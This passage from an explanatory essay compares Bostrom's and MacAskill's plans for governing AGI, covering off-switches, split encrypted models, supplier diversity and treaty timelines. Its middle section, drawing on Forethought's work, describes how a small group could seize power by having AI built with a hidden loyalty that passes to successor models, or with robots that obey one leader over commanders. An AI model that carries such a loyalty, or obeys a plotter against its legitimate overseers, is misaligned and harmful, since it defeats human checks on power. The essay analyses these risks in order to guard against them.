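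To protect them, MacAskill proposes putting half of the project's computers outside the United States and giving all the founders access to switches that could turn off the data centres. If technically feasible, engineers would also encrypt the model and split it among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it. Encryption would help protect a stored model from someone who seized it, but it would offer less protection while the model is running, because a model normally has to be unlocked to run.

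### How a small group could take power

Both plans could fail because of people inside them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey, and that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check, including in established democracies.

A head of state could replace soldiers with machines trained to follow his orders even when they are illegal. This might begin innocently, if a government facing a rival deployed the machines in a hurry without specifying what they should do if his orders broke the law. A company's chief executive could tell obedient AI engineers to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of AI, which would pass it on to its successors. Eventually the army would buy robots that would follow him instead of their commanders. A few officials or executives could also keep the most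 capable AI for themselves and use it to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a more traditional coup.

Forethought recommends that outsiders audit AI models for hidden loyalties, that developers share their strongest systems with several independent bodies, and that armies buy AI from more than one supplier. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, an army with one supplier has a 5% chance of a plotter controlling its whole force. With three equal suppliers, the chance that plotters control at least two-thirds of the force is only 0.7%, and even then the compromised systems may be loyal to different people. But the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 14%. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Buying from several suppliers is therefore safer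 only if the loyal forces can and will respond.

The 2025 work also advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. MacAskill thinks they may need one, because a project with no close competitor could stop for a few months during an explosion in AI capability to check that its systems were safe. His main hesitations about the plan include concentration of power, bureaucracy and poor decisions.

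### The plans compared

| | Open Global Investment | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Shareholders and managers, within limits set by the host government | The United States on most questions, with its allies on major ones |
| Who can leave? | Any investor can sell | The draft treaty has no procedure for leaving |
| What is meant to stop capture? | Company and government can each say no, and foreign owners may hold keys | Larger majorities, shared off-switches and a divided model |
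| What happens to outsiders? | They can buy shares, or rely on taxes and charity | They get equity and access if they do not compete, and lose AI trade if they do |

A shareholder can easily sell in protest, but would lose their influence and still live with the effects of AGI, whereas Somin's emigrant escapes a bad government's laws. Under MacAskill's plan, a country that left without training large models could presumably keep the benefits offered to outsiders and lose only its votes. If it built a competing project, the members would cut off AI trade with it. The United States could leave on much better terms than any other country, since half of the computers would be on its territory.

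Bostrom thinks his plan makes a takeover less likely because a company and a government would each have to approve what the company does, whereas a nationalised project would need only the government's approval. But he expects events to move too fast for ordinary regulation, so he suggests that officials might work inside the company or meet its leaders regularly. The more closely they work together, the easier it would be for a president and a chief executive to conspire. MacAskill's plan would involve more governments, which makes a conspiracy at the top harder, but it would do less to stop the contractor from planting a hidden loyalty in the models unless the allies had their own experts to inspect them.

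MacAskill promises more to outsiders who have no money. But the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would hold 52% of the equity, though it would have paid for its share. Countries outside the founding group have about 90% of the world's people and would be guaranteed at most 10% of the equity. The average American's stake would be more than a hundred times larger than the average outsider's, not counting any shares that outsiders bought.

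The time it takes to negotiate a treaty is a reason to favour Bostrom's plan. Intelsat's interim agreement took about two years to negotiate. The permanent one took slightly longer, then nearly two more years to come into force. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November, Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. If he is even roughly right, a treaty organisation that nobody has begun to negotiate may arrive too late. Another part of the Forethought series suggests that the United States should pause frontier development for a month once AI crosses agreed thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time for that, and Forethought is unsure that the enforcement would work.

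Christiano also wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the superintelligence halfway through its development, and nobody would then feel able to slow down. Theft is a problem for both plans, because a foreign government that owned 20% of AGI Corp might still prefer to have the whole model.

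### From the singleton to the shareholders' meeting

In 2005 Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form sooner or later, and that some problems might be unsolvable without one. His Open Global Investment plan would not create one if there were several companies. This does not mean he has withdrawn the earlier view, because he intends the plan only for the period before full superintelligence and leaves later arrangements to people with better advisers. The single-company version is closer to the 2005 note, because if AGI Corp reached superintelligence after its government had suppressed every competitor, the company and the government together might be impossible to challenge.

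In 2022 MacAskill wanted to delay the formation of a world government. He now accepts that one may arrive along with AGI, and his plan is meant to ensure that several democracies control it and that its first constitution expires. This is close to what Bostrom called a singleton "of a good type", although MacAskill hopes to avoid locking anything in.

Neither plan includes the mass surveillance that Bostrom discussed in 2019. MacAskill's project would inspect data centres to check training runs that use more than 10^27 calculations. It would also supply some of the global governance that the vulnerable world hypothesis calls for, while Bostrom's plan leaves such governance to whatever agreements governments find feasible. Neither plan would protect cities from a weapon that anyone could make at home, except by keeping the most dangerous AI models out of circulation.

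Nick Bostrom told Gulan Media in February 2026 (*Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*) that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization. He recommended that Chinese and American investors buy shares in each other's AI companies, so that each side would gain from the other's success. He warned that other countries might end up depending on the altruism of foreign powers. He advised them to host data centres and to trade whatever bargaining power they have now for assets that will still matter after an explosion in AI capability.

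He also said that people who prioritize those alive today should favour reaching superintelligence sooner, while people who value future generations equally might be more patient. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes his latest working paper on when to build superintelligence as a case for cautious acceleration, with the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer can slow down at the end only if no competitor is close behind, so this advice suits AGI Corp or MacAskill's project better than the market of several competing companies that Bostrom considers closest to the present situation.
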